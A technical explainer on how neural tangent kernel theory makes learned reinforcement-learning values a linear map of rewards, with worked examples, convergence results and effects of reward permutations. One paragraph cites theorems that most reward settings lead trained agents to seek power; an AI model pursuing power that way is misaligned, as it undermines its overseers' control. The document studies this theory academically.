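# Neural tangent kernel analysis of value learning as a linear map from reward to value

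## What are value learning, reward permutations and the neural tangent kernel?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. Many of its methods rely on a value function: an estimate, for each situation, of how much reward the agent can expect from there on. Value learning means fitting that estimate to experience, nowadays usually with a neural network. (The phrase has an unrelated use in AI safety, for teaching a machine what people care about.)

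The neural tangent kernel is a mathematical tool for describing how a very wide neural network changes as it trains. In value learning, it shows that the values such a network ends up with are a fixed matrix times the list of rewards. One can use that matrix to work out how the values, and the behaviour that follows from them, change when a designer rearranges the same rewards among the states.

### The exact value function

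The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

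Once the policy is fixed, the actions average out. What remains is a transition matrix $P$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step, and a reward vector $r$ with one expected reward per state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

$$V = r + \gamma P V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r.$$

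The inverse equals the sum $I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$, so its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the expected number of visits to state $j$ by an agent starting in state $i$, with later visits discounted.

Here is a made-up example with two states and $\gamma = 0.5$. From state 1 the agent stays or moves to state 2 with equal probability, and once in state 2 it never leaves.

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-\gamma P)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & 2/3 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

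Rewards of $(3, 0)$ give values of $(4, 0)$, and rewards of $(0, 3)$ give $(2, 6)$. Because the map from reward to value is linear, rewards of $(3, 3)$ give the sum of these values, $(6, 6)$. This linearity follows from the definition of value and does not depend on using a neural network. For a network, the question is whether training preserves the linearity and what else training adds to the learned values.

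The map from reward to value is linear as long as the policy stays fixed. The equation for the best attainable values takes a maximum over actions instead of an average, which makes it nonlinear.

### Temporal-difference learning and the semi-gradient

Solving the equations directly requires knowing $P$, which an agent usually does not. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets by with observed transitions. After seeing the agent move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm nudges the estimate at $s$ towards a target built from the estimate at $s'$:

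$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big].$$

The step size is $\eta$, and the bracket is the TD error, usually written $\delta$. In the two-state example with rewards $(0,3)$, if both estimates start at zero and $\eta = 0.5$, a transition from state 2 to itself has target 3 and raises $V(2)$ to 1.5. A later transition from state 1 to state 2 has target $0 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ and raises $V(1)$ to 0.375. The reward in state 1 is zero, so $V(1)$ rises only because $V(2)$ has already risen. Using current estimates in the target is called bootstrapping.

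With one table entry per state, the procedure converges to the correct values. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, write the averaged, small-step version as $dV/dt = r - (I-\gamma P)V$, ignoring how often the agent visits each state. Under this equation, $V$ converges to $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}r$, and the error along an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, so the rates are 0.5 and 0.75, and the error that both states share equally shrinks most slowly.

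A neural network replaces the table with a function $V_\theta(s)$ of parameters $\theta$, and the update becomes $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s)$. This is gradient descent on the squared TD error with the target $r + \gamma V_\theta(s')$ treated as a constant, even though the target also depends on $\theta$. The update is called a "semi-gradient" because it accounts for the effect of changing $\theta$ on the estimate but ignores the effect on the target (McGill University lecture material, 2022).

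*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) describes each step as ordinary regression towards a frozen target, which then moves because the network producing it has changed. The average update therefore need not be the gradient of any fixed objective, and with function approximation it can oscillate or diverge. Two calculations, derived here from the update rule, illustrate this. In the two-state table, the update's matrix of derivatives is $-(I - \gamma P)$, whose off-diagonal entries are 0.25 and 0. A gradient field always has a symmetric matrix of derivatives, so even tabular TD is not descending any objective, although it still converges. For an example of divergence, consider a model with a single parameter $w$ that assigns value $w$ to one state and $2w$ to its successor, with zero reward and $\gamma = 0.9$. The TD error is $1.8w - w = 0.8w$, so an agent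 that trains on this transition alone pushes $w$ further from zero at every step, even though $w = 0$ is the right answer.

### Reading off a policy, and permuting the rewards

An agent uses values to choose actions. In each state, the greedy policy picks the action with the largest immediate reward plus discounted expected value of the next state. If the values are exact for the current policy, switching to the greedy policy never makes the agent worse off. Suppose an agent starts in a third state, which has no reward, and can move to either state of the example. Under rewards $(3,0)$, the values of those two states are 4 and 0, so the greedy policy enters state 1. Under $(0,3)$, they are 2 and 6, so it enters state 2.

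The policy depends only on how the actions' scores compare. Adding 100 to the value of every state raises every action's score by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. A network can therefore produce the right policy even when its values are far off. Small errors can still lead to the wrong policy if two actions have similar scores and the errors reverse their order.

Changing the rewards from $(3,0)$ to $(0,3)$ is a reward permutation, which reassigns the same reward numbers to different states without changing the environment or the agent's observations. A permutation matrix $\Pi$ turns $r$ into $\Pi r$, and the exact values become $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}\Pi r$. Because $P$ stays the same, swapping the two rewards turned $(4,0)$ into $(2,6)$ rather than $(0,4)$. The values would have become $(0,4)$ if the states had also swapped their transitions and observations, since that would only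 rename the states.

An example with three outcomes shows why counting permutations might be interesting. Suppose one action ends the episode at outcome A, while another opens a door to a room from which the agent can reach B or C. Rewards of 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and the six resulting vectors make up the orbit of the reward vector. If two of the rewards were equal, the orbit would contain only three distinct vectors. In four of the six assignments, the 5 is behind the door, so an agent with correct values and a discount factor close to 1 opens the door in most of the orbit, because more outcomes are behind it.

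Some theorems about power-seeking count the parameter settings that lead a decision-maker to a given set of outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that if permuting a decision-maker's parameters can redirect it to a larger set of outcomes, most parameter settings tend to lead it to that set. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the prediction to trained agents insofar as their policies optimise the reward from training. For the prediction to apply, permuting the rewards must therefore change the policy that training produces.

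### The neural tangent kernel

When values are stored in a table, an update at one state changes only that state's entry. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update at one state also shifts its predictions at others. The neural tangent kernel measures how large these shifts are.

Start from the first-order expansion of a network $f(x;\theta)$ around its initial parameters $\theta_0$:

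$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

This approximation is linear in the parameters, though it can still be a complicated function of the input $x$. Now make one update at an input $x'$ with error $\delta$. The parameters move by $\eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$. Putting that into the expansion, the prediction at $x$ moves by $\eta\,\delta\,K(x,x')$, where

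$$K(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{\partial f(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_k}\,\frac{\partial f(x';\theta)}{\partial \theta_k}\,\bigg|_{\theta=\theta_0}.$$

The sum has one term for each parameter $\theta_k$ and is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the kernel. A large $K(x,x')$ means that learning about $x'$ carries over strongly to $x$, and zero means that it does not carry over at all. For a table, $K$ is the identity matrix. $K$ measures only how an update at one state changes the value of the other. As Lyle and colleagues point out, a high $K$ between two states does not mean that their values are alike at the start.

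In an ordinary network the gradients depend on the parameters, so the kernel drifts as training goes on. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the drift vanishes as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. A toy network without a nonlinearity, with algebra derived here, shows the mechanism. Let

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i b_i x,$$

with $m$ hidden units and all weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its kernel at $x = x' = 1$ is the average of $a_i^2 + b_i^2$ over the units. For large $m$ that average is close to 2 whatever the random draw, by the law of large numbers. Then take one update at $x=1$ with $\eta\delta = 0.5$, from a starting output of zero. The output rises by 1. The kernel rises by $0.5/m$, which is 0.005 for a hundred units and 0.00005 for ten thousand. Every weight moves a little, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt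 m$, and the many small moves add up in the output while their effect on the kernel averages away.

The same two results hold more generally for fully connected networks with this kind of scaling. The kernel at initialisation converges to a deterministic limit, and it stays at that limit during training. Jacot and colleagues also checked networks of depth four numerically, with ten random initialisations at each of two widths. After 200 steps of gradient descent, the kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000.

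In the theorem, the limiting kernel depends on the network's depth, its nonlinearity, the variance of its initial weights and the two inputs. It does not depend on the rewards, so permuting them does not change it. The proof allows quite general training signals, including ones that depend on another network, provided that their accumulated size stays bounded over the training period. Ordinary least-squares regression meets this condition because its errors only shrink. TD errors can grow, as the runaway parameter above shows, so the kernel is guaranteed to stay constant in TD learning only as long as the accumulated size of the errors stays bounded. The formula for what a wide network predicts after regression also does not apply once the targets are bootstrapped, as Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*.

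### Lazy training and feature learning

A wide network can have a fixed kernel, which makes it a kernel method, but not all wide networks have one. A network's kernel can also be fixed for reasons other than width.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the effect to the scale of the model's output. They call training lazy when the loss falls substantially while the model's gradients barely change. For a squared loss this happens when

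$$\kappa = \frac{(\text{distance from initial output to target}) \times (\text{size of second derivative})}{(\text{size of first derivative})^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. Multiply the output by a factor $\alpha$, keeping the initial output near zero, and $\kappa$ falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$. The reason is easy to picture. A model with a large multiplier needs only a tiny change of parameters to hit its targets, and over a tiny distance any smooth function is nearly straight. For an initial output of zero and a fixed training time, they prove that the parameters move by an amount of order $1/\alpha$ and that the output stays within order $1/\alpha$ of the linearised model's. Nothing in the argument is special to neural networks.

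The toy network can also be scaled so that its kernel changes during training. If its output is divided by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, and the step size is made $m$ times larger so that the output still rises by 1 in one update, the weights change by an amount that does not shrink with width. The kernel (multiplied by $m$ to match the new scale) goes from 2 to 2.5, whether the network has a hundred units or a billion. Training in which the internal representation and the kernel adapt to the task is called feature learning, or "rich" training.

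In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe two infinite-width limits that differ in how strongly the final layer is scaled down, and report that researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features. They reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the larger network's weights grow and cluster around the three relevant directions. With a multiplier of 30, the loss drops but the weights barely change from their initial values.

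Chizat and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost in the lazy regime by comparing ordinary and linearised training of two widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Linearising the training lowered test accuracy from 89.7% to 61.7% for one classifier (VGG-11) and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the other (ResNet). Linear methods on features that involve no learning did better than either linearised network, at 82.3% and 84.2%. Some of the shortfall is an optimisation problem, since the linearised networks did not fit even their training data well, and the paper cites a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that successful image classifiers are effectively kernel methods. It may not apply to every kind of training, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models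 happens close to the linearised regime.

The distinction between lazy and rich learning is also coarse. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, tracked the geometry of representations inside image classifiers and found distinct stages and strategies of learning among networks that would all count as rich. Knowing that a network's kernel changed therefore gives only a weak description of what it learned, although a fixed kernel would almost completely determine its training dynamics.

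In TD learning with a fixed kernel, rewards affect the learned values only through the TD error. With feature learning, they also change the kernel, and therefore how later errors spread from state to state, which makes convergence harder to guarantee. According to a comparison by Settai and colleagues, earlier convergence proofs for neural TD covered either feature learning or the convergence of the final network, but not both. Their own proof covers both for two-layer networks, but it relies on adding noise and a penalty on large weights to training, strong enough to outweigh the effect of the moving target. These additions bias the learned values.

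## How does training with a fixed kernel turn rewards into values?

With a fixed kernel, a TD update at one state shifts the prediction at every other state by a known multiple of the TD error. Adding up these shifts over training gives the matrix that turns rewards into learned values.

### From parameter updates to value updates

Suppose the policy is fixed and training draws transitions at random, with a fraction $d_i$ of them starting in state $i$. The average TD error at state $i$ is

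$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_j P_{ij} V_j - V_i.$$

If the semi-gradient steps are very small, the randomness of the draws averages out and the parameters follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sum_i d_i\,\delta_i\,\nabla_\theta V(i).$$

Time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so a thousand steps of size 0.01 take training to $t = 10$.

The chain rule then gives the change in the values. $V(j)$ changes at a rate equal to the inner product of its own gradient with $d\theta/dt$. That produces the inner products $\nabla_\theta V(j)^\top \nabla_\theta V(i)$, which are the kernel entries $K(j,i)$:

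$$\frac{dV(j)}{dt} = \sum_i K(j,i)\, d_i\, \delta_i.$$

Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with the fractions $d_i$ on its diagonal. For all states at once, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = K D\,(r + \gamma P V - V).$$

The equation depends on the environment's transitions through $P$, on the data through $D$ and on the network through $K$. The rewards appear only in the TD error. Lyle and colleagues give the same equation without $D$, which amounts to updating every state equally often. *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (Agazzi and Lu, 2019) sets $d_i$ to the long-run fraction of time that an agent following the policy spends in state $i$.

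If the algorithm used the full gradient instead of the semi-gradient, it would also differentiate the target, and the matrix $(I-\gamma P)^\top$ would appear between $K$ and $D$ in the equation.

In the fixed-kernel regime $K$ is constant, so the equation for $V$ is a linear differential equation with constant coefficients.

### Solving for the matrix

Write $V^* = (I-\gamma P)^{-1} r$ for the exact values and $G = KD(I-\gamma P)$. Since $r = (I-\gamma P)V^*$, the equation says that the distance from the exact values evolves as

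$$\frac{d}{dt}(V - V^*) = -G\,(V - V^*).$$

Its solution uses the matrix exponential $e^{-tG} = I - tG + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2G^2 - \dots$. Starting from initial predictions $V_0$, training reaches

$$V_t = e^{-tG} V_0 + (I - e^{-tG})(I-\gamma P)^{-1} r.$$

The matrix in front of $r$ is the reward-to-value matrix at time $t$:

$$M_t = (I - e^{-tG})(I-\gamma P)^{-1}.$$

Lyle and colleagues give this solution for a table, where $K$ is the identity. The version with a kernel and sampling weights is derived here, as are the numerical examples below. Training converges if every eigenvalue of $G$ has a positive real part, because $e^{-tG}$ then decays to zero. In that case, the limit doesn't depend on $K$, provided that training samples every state. If an eigenvalue has a negative real part, the values generally diverge.

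Expanding $M_t$ for small $t$ shows the order in which the ingredients take effect:

$$M_t = t\,KD - \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\, KD(I-\gamma P)KD + \dots$$

At first, the network only spreads each reward to states that have a large kernel entry with the rewarded state, in proportion to how often training visits the rewarded state. Transitions first affect the values in the $t^2$ term, which contains $\gamma\, KDPKD$. Read from right to left, this product spreads a reward through the kernel, passes it back along one transition by bootstrapping, and spreads it through the kernel again.

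The earlier two-state example makes this concrete. From state 1 the agent stays or moves to state 2 with equal probability, state 2 is permanent, and $\gamma = 0.5$. Suppose training samples both states equally often and the kernel is 1 for a state with itself and 0.5 between the two states. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.375 & 0 \\ 0.1875 & 0.1875 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_t = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac43(1-q^2) & \tfrac23(1-q^2) \\ \tfrac43(q-q^2) & \tfrac23(q-q^2) + 2(1-q) \end{pmatrix},$$

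where $q = e^{-0.1875t}$ falls from 1 to 0 during training. When $q = 0.5$, at about $t = 3.7$, the matrix is

$$M_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.33 & 1.17 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At that point, rewards of $(3,0)$ give learned values of $(3,1)$, compared with exact values of $(4,0)$. Rewards of $(0,3)$ give $(1.5, 3.5)$, compared with $(2,6)$. Three of the four learned values are off by at least 1, but an agent choosing which of the two states to enter would already choose correctly under both reward assignments.

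The entry 0.33 is entirely due to the kernel. An agent in state 2 never returns to state 1, so a reward in state 1 should not affect the value of state 2, and it never does when values are stored in a table. In the network, learning about state 1 also raises the prediction at state 2. This unwanted weight peaks at one third, at about $t=3.7$, then fades as the TD errors at state 2 correct it. Stopping early therefore leaves some of the kernel's effect in the values, even when longer training would remove it.

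### The same map for a finite dataset

In practice, training uses a finite list of recorded transitions, and the agent may later need the value of a state that is not on the list. Zanger and colleagues solved this case. Suppose the $i$-th of $N$ transitions goes from input $x_i$ to input $x_i'$ with reward $r_i$. Let $X$ be the list of starting inputs and $X'$ the list of next inputs. In their setting, an input combines a state, an action and a code for the policy, and the action in $x_i'$ comes from the policy whose value the network is learning. With a single policy and no separate values for actions, the inputs are just states.

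The formula needs three collections of kernel entries (Zanger and colleagues write $\Theta$ for the kernel):

- $K(X,X)$ is an $N \times N$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $K(x_i, x_j)$.
- $K(X',X)$ has the same size, with entries $K(x_i', x_j)$.
- $K(x,X)$ is a row of $N$ entries that link the queried input $x$ to the starting inputs.

Let $A = K(X,X) - \gamma K(X',X)$. An update at transition $j$ raises the prediction at $x_i$ in proportion to $K(x_i,x_j)$ and raises the target for that prediction in proportion to $\gamma K(x_i',x_j)$. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the difference, so it measures how much the update reduces the TD error at transition $i$. If the update moves the target as much as the prediction, $A_{ij}$ is zero and the error does not change.

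With the $N$ TD errors in a vector $\delta$, training follows $d\delta/dt = -A\delta$. If the errors die out, the errors at each transition add up over time to $A^{-1}\delta_0$, where $\delta_0$ holds the errors at the start. Multiplying these totals by the kernel entries for $x$ gives the whole change in the prediction there:

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,A^{-1}\big[\,r + \gamma f_0(X') - f_0(X)\,\big].$$

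Here $f_0$ is the untrained network and $f_\infty$ the trained one. For training that stops at time $t$, replace $A^{-1}$ with $A^{-1}(I - e^{-tA})$. (The appendix of Zanger and colleagues prints this finite-time version with a sign reversed, but the converged formula is correct.)

An infinitely wide network with the usual Gaussian initial weights has outputs that average to zero over random initialisations. The terms with $f_0$ therefore vanish on average, leaving the mean in Theorem 1 of Zanger and colleagues:

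$$\mathbb{E}[f_\infty(x)] = K(x,X)\,\big[K(X,X) - \gamma K(X',X)\big]^{-1} r.$$

The matrix in front of $r$ is the converged reward-to-value matrix $M$, with one row for each queried input and one column for each recorded transition. The pairing of each $x_i$ with its $x_i'$ carries the information about the environment, so computing $M$ doesn't require a separate matrix of transition probabilities.

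Consider a dataset of just two transitions, from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to itself, with the same kernel and discount factor as before. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the first row appears because an update at state 2 raises the prediction at state 1 by 0.5 and the discounted target by the same amount. Suppose a state 3 is not in the data and has kernel entries of 0.6 and 0.2 with states 1 and 2. Its row of $M$ is $(0.67, 0.4)$. Rewards of $(3,0)$ on the two transitions give it a mean value of 2, and rewards of $(0,3)$ give it 1.2. The data contain no transitions from state 3, so these values depend on how similar the network's gradients are at state 3 and at the two recorded states.

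The formula for a dataset and the formula with $D$ describe the same training process, up to a rescaling of time, if $d_i$ is the fraction of recorded transitions that start in state $i$ and $P$ contains the recorded transition frequencies. But $A^{-1}$ exists only if no starting input occurs twice. If the data contain two transitions from the same state to different successors, no value function can bring both TD errors to zero. The equation with $D$ still works in that case because it averages the errors at each state first. This matters for environments with random transitions, where repeated visits are the only way to learn the probabilities.

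### What the random start adds

A single trained network does not equal the average over initialisations. Collecting the terms with $f_0$ in the converged formula gives

$$f_\infty(x) = M r + b, \qquad b = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,A^{-1}\big[\gamma f_0(X') - f_0(X)\big].$$

The offset $b$ depends on the random seed, the data and the kernel, but not on the rewards, so for a given seed the map from reward to value is affine (linear plus a constant). Averaged over seeds, the map is linear.

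Suppose a network starts with outputs of 1, −1 and 0.5 at the three states of the example. The offset at state 3 is then −0.3, so rewards of $(3,0)$ give a value of 1.7 instead of 2, and rewards of $(0,3)$ give 0.9 instead of 1.2. Permuting the rewards lowers the value by 0.8 with or without the offset, because the offset cancels when one subtracts the outputs of two networks with the same seed. The difference is always $M(\Pi r - r)$. One can measure $M$ the same way, by training from one seed with the real rewards and again with all rewards set to zero, then subtracting the outputs.

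Theorem 1 also gives the covariance of the trained values over random seeds, which does not depend on the rewards. If a designer permutes the rewards and trains new networks on the same transitions, the average prediction changes from $Mr$ to $M\Pi r$, but the covariance stays the same. An individual network's policy can still depend on its seed wherever the offsets are large compared with the differences in value between the available options.

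Agazzi and Lu, following Chizat and colleagues, remove the offset by making half of the hidden units copies of the other half with the sign of the output weight reversed. The copies cancel the originals at the start of training, so the initial output is exactly zero and the map from reward to value is linear even for a single network.

### When real networks stay close to the solution

These formulas all require the kernel to stay constant. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues guarantees this in the infinite-width limit if the accumulated size of the TD errors stays bounded. Zanger and colleagues argue that it does when $A$ is positive definite, because the errors then shrink exponentially. But their argument is incomplete because it bounds the errors of the linearised network, while the theorem requires a bound for the actual network, and the two are known to agree only once the theorem applies.

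Agazzi and Lu avoid this circularity. They multiply the network's output by a factor $\alpha$, as Chizat and colleagues did for ordinary regression. Agazzi and Lu first assume that the parameters stay within a small ball around their starting point, where the gradients barely change. They then show that the errors shrink fast enough to keep the parameters inside the ball. Chizat and colleagues could rely on gradient descent lowering a loss, but semi-gradient TD does not descend any fixed objective, so Agazzi and Lu instead show that the distance to the exact values keeps falling.

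Their theorem for over-parametrised models makes these assumptions:

- The agent's long-run behaviour visits every state, and training samples states with those frequencies.
- The number of states is finite, and the gradients at different states are linearly independent at the start, which requires at least as many parameters as states.
- The network's derivative changes smoothly with the parameters, and the initial output is small.
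- $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha_0$.

Under these conditions, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-(1-\gamma)t/(2c^2)}$. The constant $c$ relates two measures of the error, one based on the inverse of the kernel and one on the sampling frequencies. If the initial output is also of order $1/\alpha$, the parameters stay within order $1/\alpha$ of their initial values. Because the derivative is smooth, the kernel also changes by order $1/\alpha$, so $M_t$ describes the training more accurately as $\alpha$ grows.

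The threshold $\alpha_0$ is proportional to the size of the exact values and inversely proportional to $(1-\gamma)^2$. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the threshold by 100 if the exact values stay the same size, and by more if they grow, as they usually do with a longer horizon. The size of the exact values also depends on which states hold the rewards, so the threshold can differ between permutations of the same rewards. Because an orbit contains finitely many reward assignments, some $\alpha$ is large enough for all of them.

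Agazzi and Lu concede that over-parametrisation is unrealistic for systems such as AlphaGo, which has far more states than parameters. For models with fewer parameters than states, they prove that training converges exponentially to a local solution if the initial output is zero and $\alpha$ is large enough. The error of that solution is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times (ten times when $\gamma=0.9$) the smallest error any linearised model could achieve, plus a term of order $1/\alpha$.

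The map from reward to value remains linear in this case, up to the $1/\alpha$ correction. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the network's initial gradients at each state, so that $K = \Phi\Phi^\top$. If its columns are linearly independent, the standard solution for linear TD gives

$$M = \Phi\,\big[\Phi^\top D (I-\gamma P)\Phi\big]^{-1}\Phi^\top D.$$

When the model cannot fit all states at once, the converged matrix still depends on the sampling weights and the gradients, because reducing the error in some states increases it in others.

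To illustrate the effect of $\alpha$, Agazzi and Lu used a known counterexample in which a one-parameter model traces out a spiral in the space of value functions of a three-state environment. With $\alpha = 1$, TD drives the parameter outwards along the spiral and diverges. With $\alpha = 100$, the spiral near the start is almost straight at the relevant scale, and TD converges. They also trained small networks with one hidden layer. One with 100 hidden units and $\alpha = 500$ converged exponentially to the exact values of a 30-state environment for each of five discount factors between 0.8 and 0.9. The usual random initialisation of a network with $N$ hidden units is equivalent to $\alpha = \sqrt N$, which is only 10 here. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem for a strongly scaled model but provides little evidence about an ordinary network of that size.

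Other proofs cover different algorithms and sampling assumptions. At about the same time, David Brandfonbrener and Joan Bruna proved that TD converges in environments that are close to reversible, meaning that in the long run the agent moves from $i$ to $j$ about as often as from $j$ to $i$. In an exactly reversible environment, $DP$ is symmetric and TD becomes a form of gradient descent. Qi Cai and colleagues, in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning* (2019), proved that a modified version of TD reaches the global optimum in very wide networks at a sublinear rate, meaning that the error falls as a power of the number of steps rather than exponentially.

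These proofs compare the network with its linearisation. For example, *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines two semi-gradients for each transition. One uses the current network's predictions and gradients, and the other uses the linearised network's predictions and the initial gradients. If the two stay close, the known convergence of linear TD carries over to the network with a small error.

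Pan Xu and Quanquan Gu (2020) extended the theory to Q-learning, where the target uses the best next action instead of the one a fixed policy takes. According to *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026), Xu and Gu proved that a sufficiently wide network finds the optimal policy with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. Their proof does not assume independent samples, so the data can come from an agent moving through its environment. The network stays close to its linearisation, but the learned values are not linear in the rewards, because choosing the best next action is nonlinear.

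### Changing mini-batches and frozen targets

The formulas so far assume that training uses all the data at once and that the target changes with every update. Practical systems such as deep Q-networks instead train on small batches drawn from a buffer of past experience, and they compute targets from a frozen copy of the network that they refresh only occasionally.

St-Arnaud and colleagues solve the fixed-kernel equation for this kind of training, in environments without randomness. Suppose that from time $t_b$ the network trains on batch $X_b$ with rewards $r_b$, and let $\hat f$ be the frozen copy. Until the next batch arrives, and in the notation used above,

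$$f_t(x) = f_{t_b}(x) + K(x,X_b)\,K(X_b,X_b)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-(t-t_b)K(X_b,X_b)}\big)\big[\,r_b + \gamma \hat f(X_b') - f_{t_b}(X_b)\,\big].$$

Training on the next batch starts where the previous batch left the network, so the network follows a continuous path with a kink at each change of batch. One can compute this path without training a network, and the computation required grows with the square of the number of batches.

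Updates no longer move the target, so the term $\gamma K(X',X)$ disappears from the exponent and training becomes ordinary regression. The errors on a batch shrink if its inputs are distinct, because $K(X_b,X_b)$ is then positive definite. Instability can still build up from one refresh of the frozen copy to the next. If the network fits the whole dataset before each refresh, each refresh multiplies the remaining error by a matrix with the same eigenvalues as $\gamma K(X,X)^{-1}K(X',X)$. This step and the conclusions in the next two paragraphs are derived here. In the two-transition example the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0, so the error eventually halves with each refresh. An eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value would make it grow.

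With a fixed dataset and a fixed policy, the refreshes reach the same values as continuous TD if they converge. In both procedures, the network's change from its starting point is a combination of the kernel rows for the recorded inputs, and if $A$ is invertible, only one such combination brings all the TD errors to zero. Frozen targets therefore affect the path of training and its stability, but they don't change $M$.

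When batches change during training, each one applies an affine map to the current values and the rewards. A sequence of affine maps is also affine, so the values stay linear in the rewards, apart from an offset, as long as the rewards do not affect which batches arrive, when they arrive or which next actions the targets use. The matrix that maps rewards to values now depends on the order of the batches. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove their formula for Q-learning, where the frozen copy selects the best next action. Changing the rewards can change that selection when the copy is refreshed, so their map is only piecewise linear, with a different matrix for each pattern of selected actions.

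St-Arnaud and colleagues describe their paper as the first to extend NTK theory to reinforcement learning with time-varying mini-batches and TD updates. Compared with the earlier formulas, this is fair for the combination of the two, because neither Lyle and colleagues nor Zanger and colleagues treat changing batches. A broader claim would be wrong, because Zanger and colleagues had already published a closed form for neural TD in 2025, both for finite training times and at convergence. St-Arnaud and colleagues do not cite this work, and they overlook its finite-time solution when they write that existing work uses NTK theory "strictly for asymptotic proofs". They credit Lyle and colleagues with a closed-form solution for kernels, but Lyle and colleagues solved the equation explicitly only for a table and left the kernel version as a differential equation.

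### Regularised training

Designers often add a penalty that keeps the weights from moving too far. Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues (2026), in *An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning*, extend NTK theory to semi-gradient TD with regularisation of this kind. For a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the initial weights, the linearised update leads to a simple formula, derived here:

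$$M_\beta = K(x,X)\,\big[K(X,X) - \gamma K(X',X) + \beta I\big]^{-1}.$$

The map from reward to value is still linear. The penalty adds $\beta$ to every eigenvalue of $A$, so a large enough $\beta$ makes training converge even where plain TD would diverge, at the price of biased values. In the two-transition example, the matrices for states 1 and 2 without a penalty and with $\beta = 0.5$ are

$$M_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{0.5} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

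The penalty halves the effect of state 2's reward on both values. It also gives state 1's reward a weight of 0.2 in the value of state 2, even though the agent never returns to state 1 from state 2. Early stopping had a similar effect in the previous example, but further training would have removed it, whereas with a penalty the kernel still influences the values however long training continues.

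Wu and colleagues study the spread of predictions over random seeds, which many exploration methods use to measure how uncertain the agent should be. In supervised learning, this spread differs from the uncertainty that Bayesian inference would assign, but known methods can correct the mismatch. Wu and colleagues prove that no such correction is possible for semi-gradient TD. They instead derive an upper confidence bound for the value function directly and show that a neural network can estimate it.

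## When does the kernel change the values the network ends with?

A network with a fixed kernel ends with the exact values, whatever the kernel, if training samples every state, the kernel matrix is invertible and training converges. Strong generalisation between two states therefore often doesn't make their final values similar.

### Why the kernel cancels

In the fixed-kernel regime, the values stop changing when

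$$KD\,(r + \gamma PV - V) = 0.$$

The matrix $D$ is invertible if training samples every state. If $K$ is invertible too, multiplying both sides by the inverse of $KD$ leaves $r + \gamma PV - V = 0$, and the exact values are the only solution. The kernel controls how a TD error at one state changes the values at others, so it has no effect once every TD error is zero.

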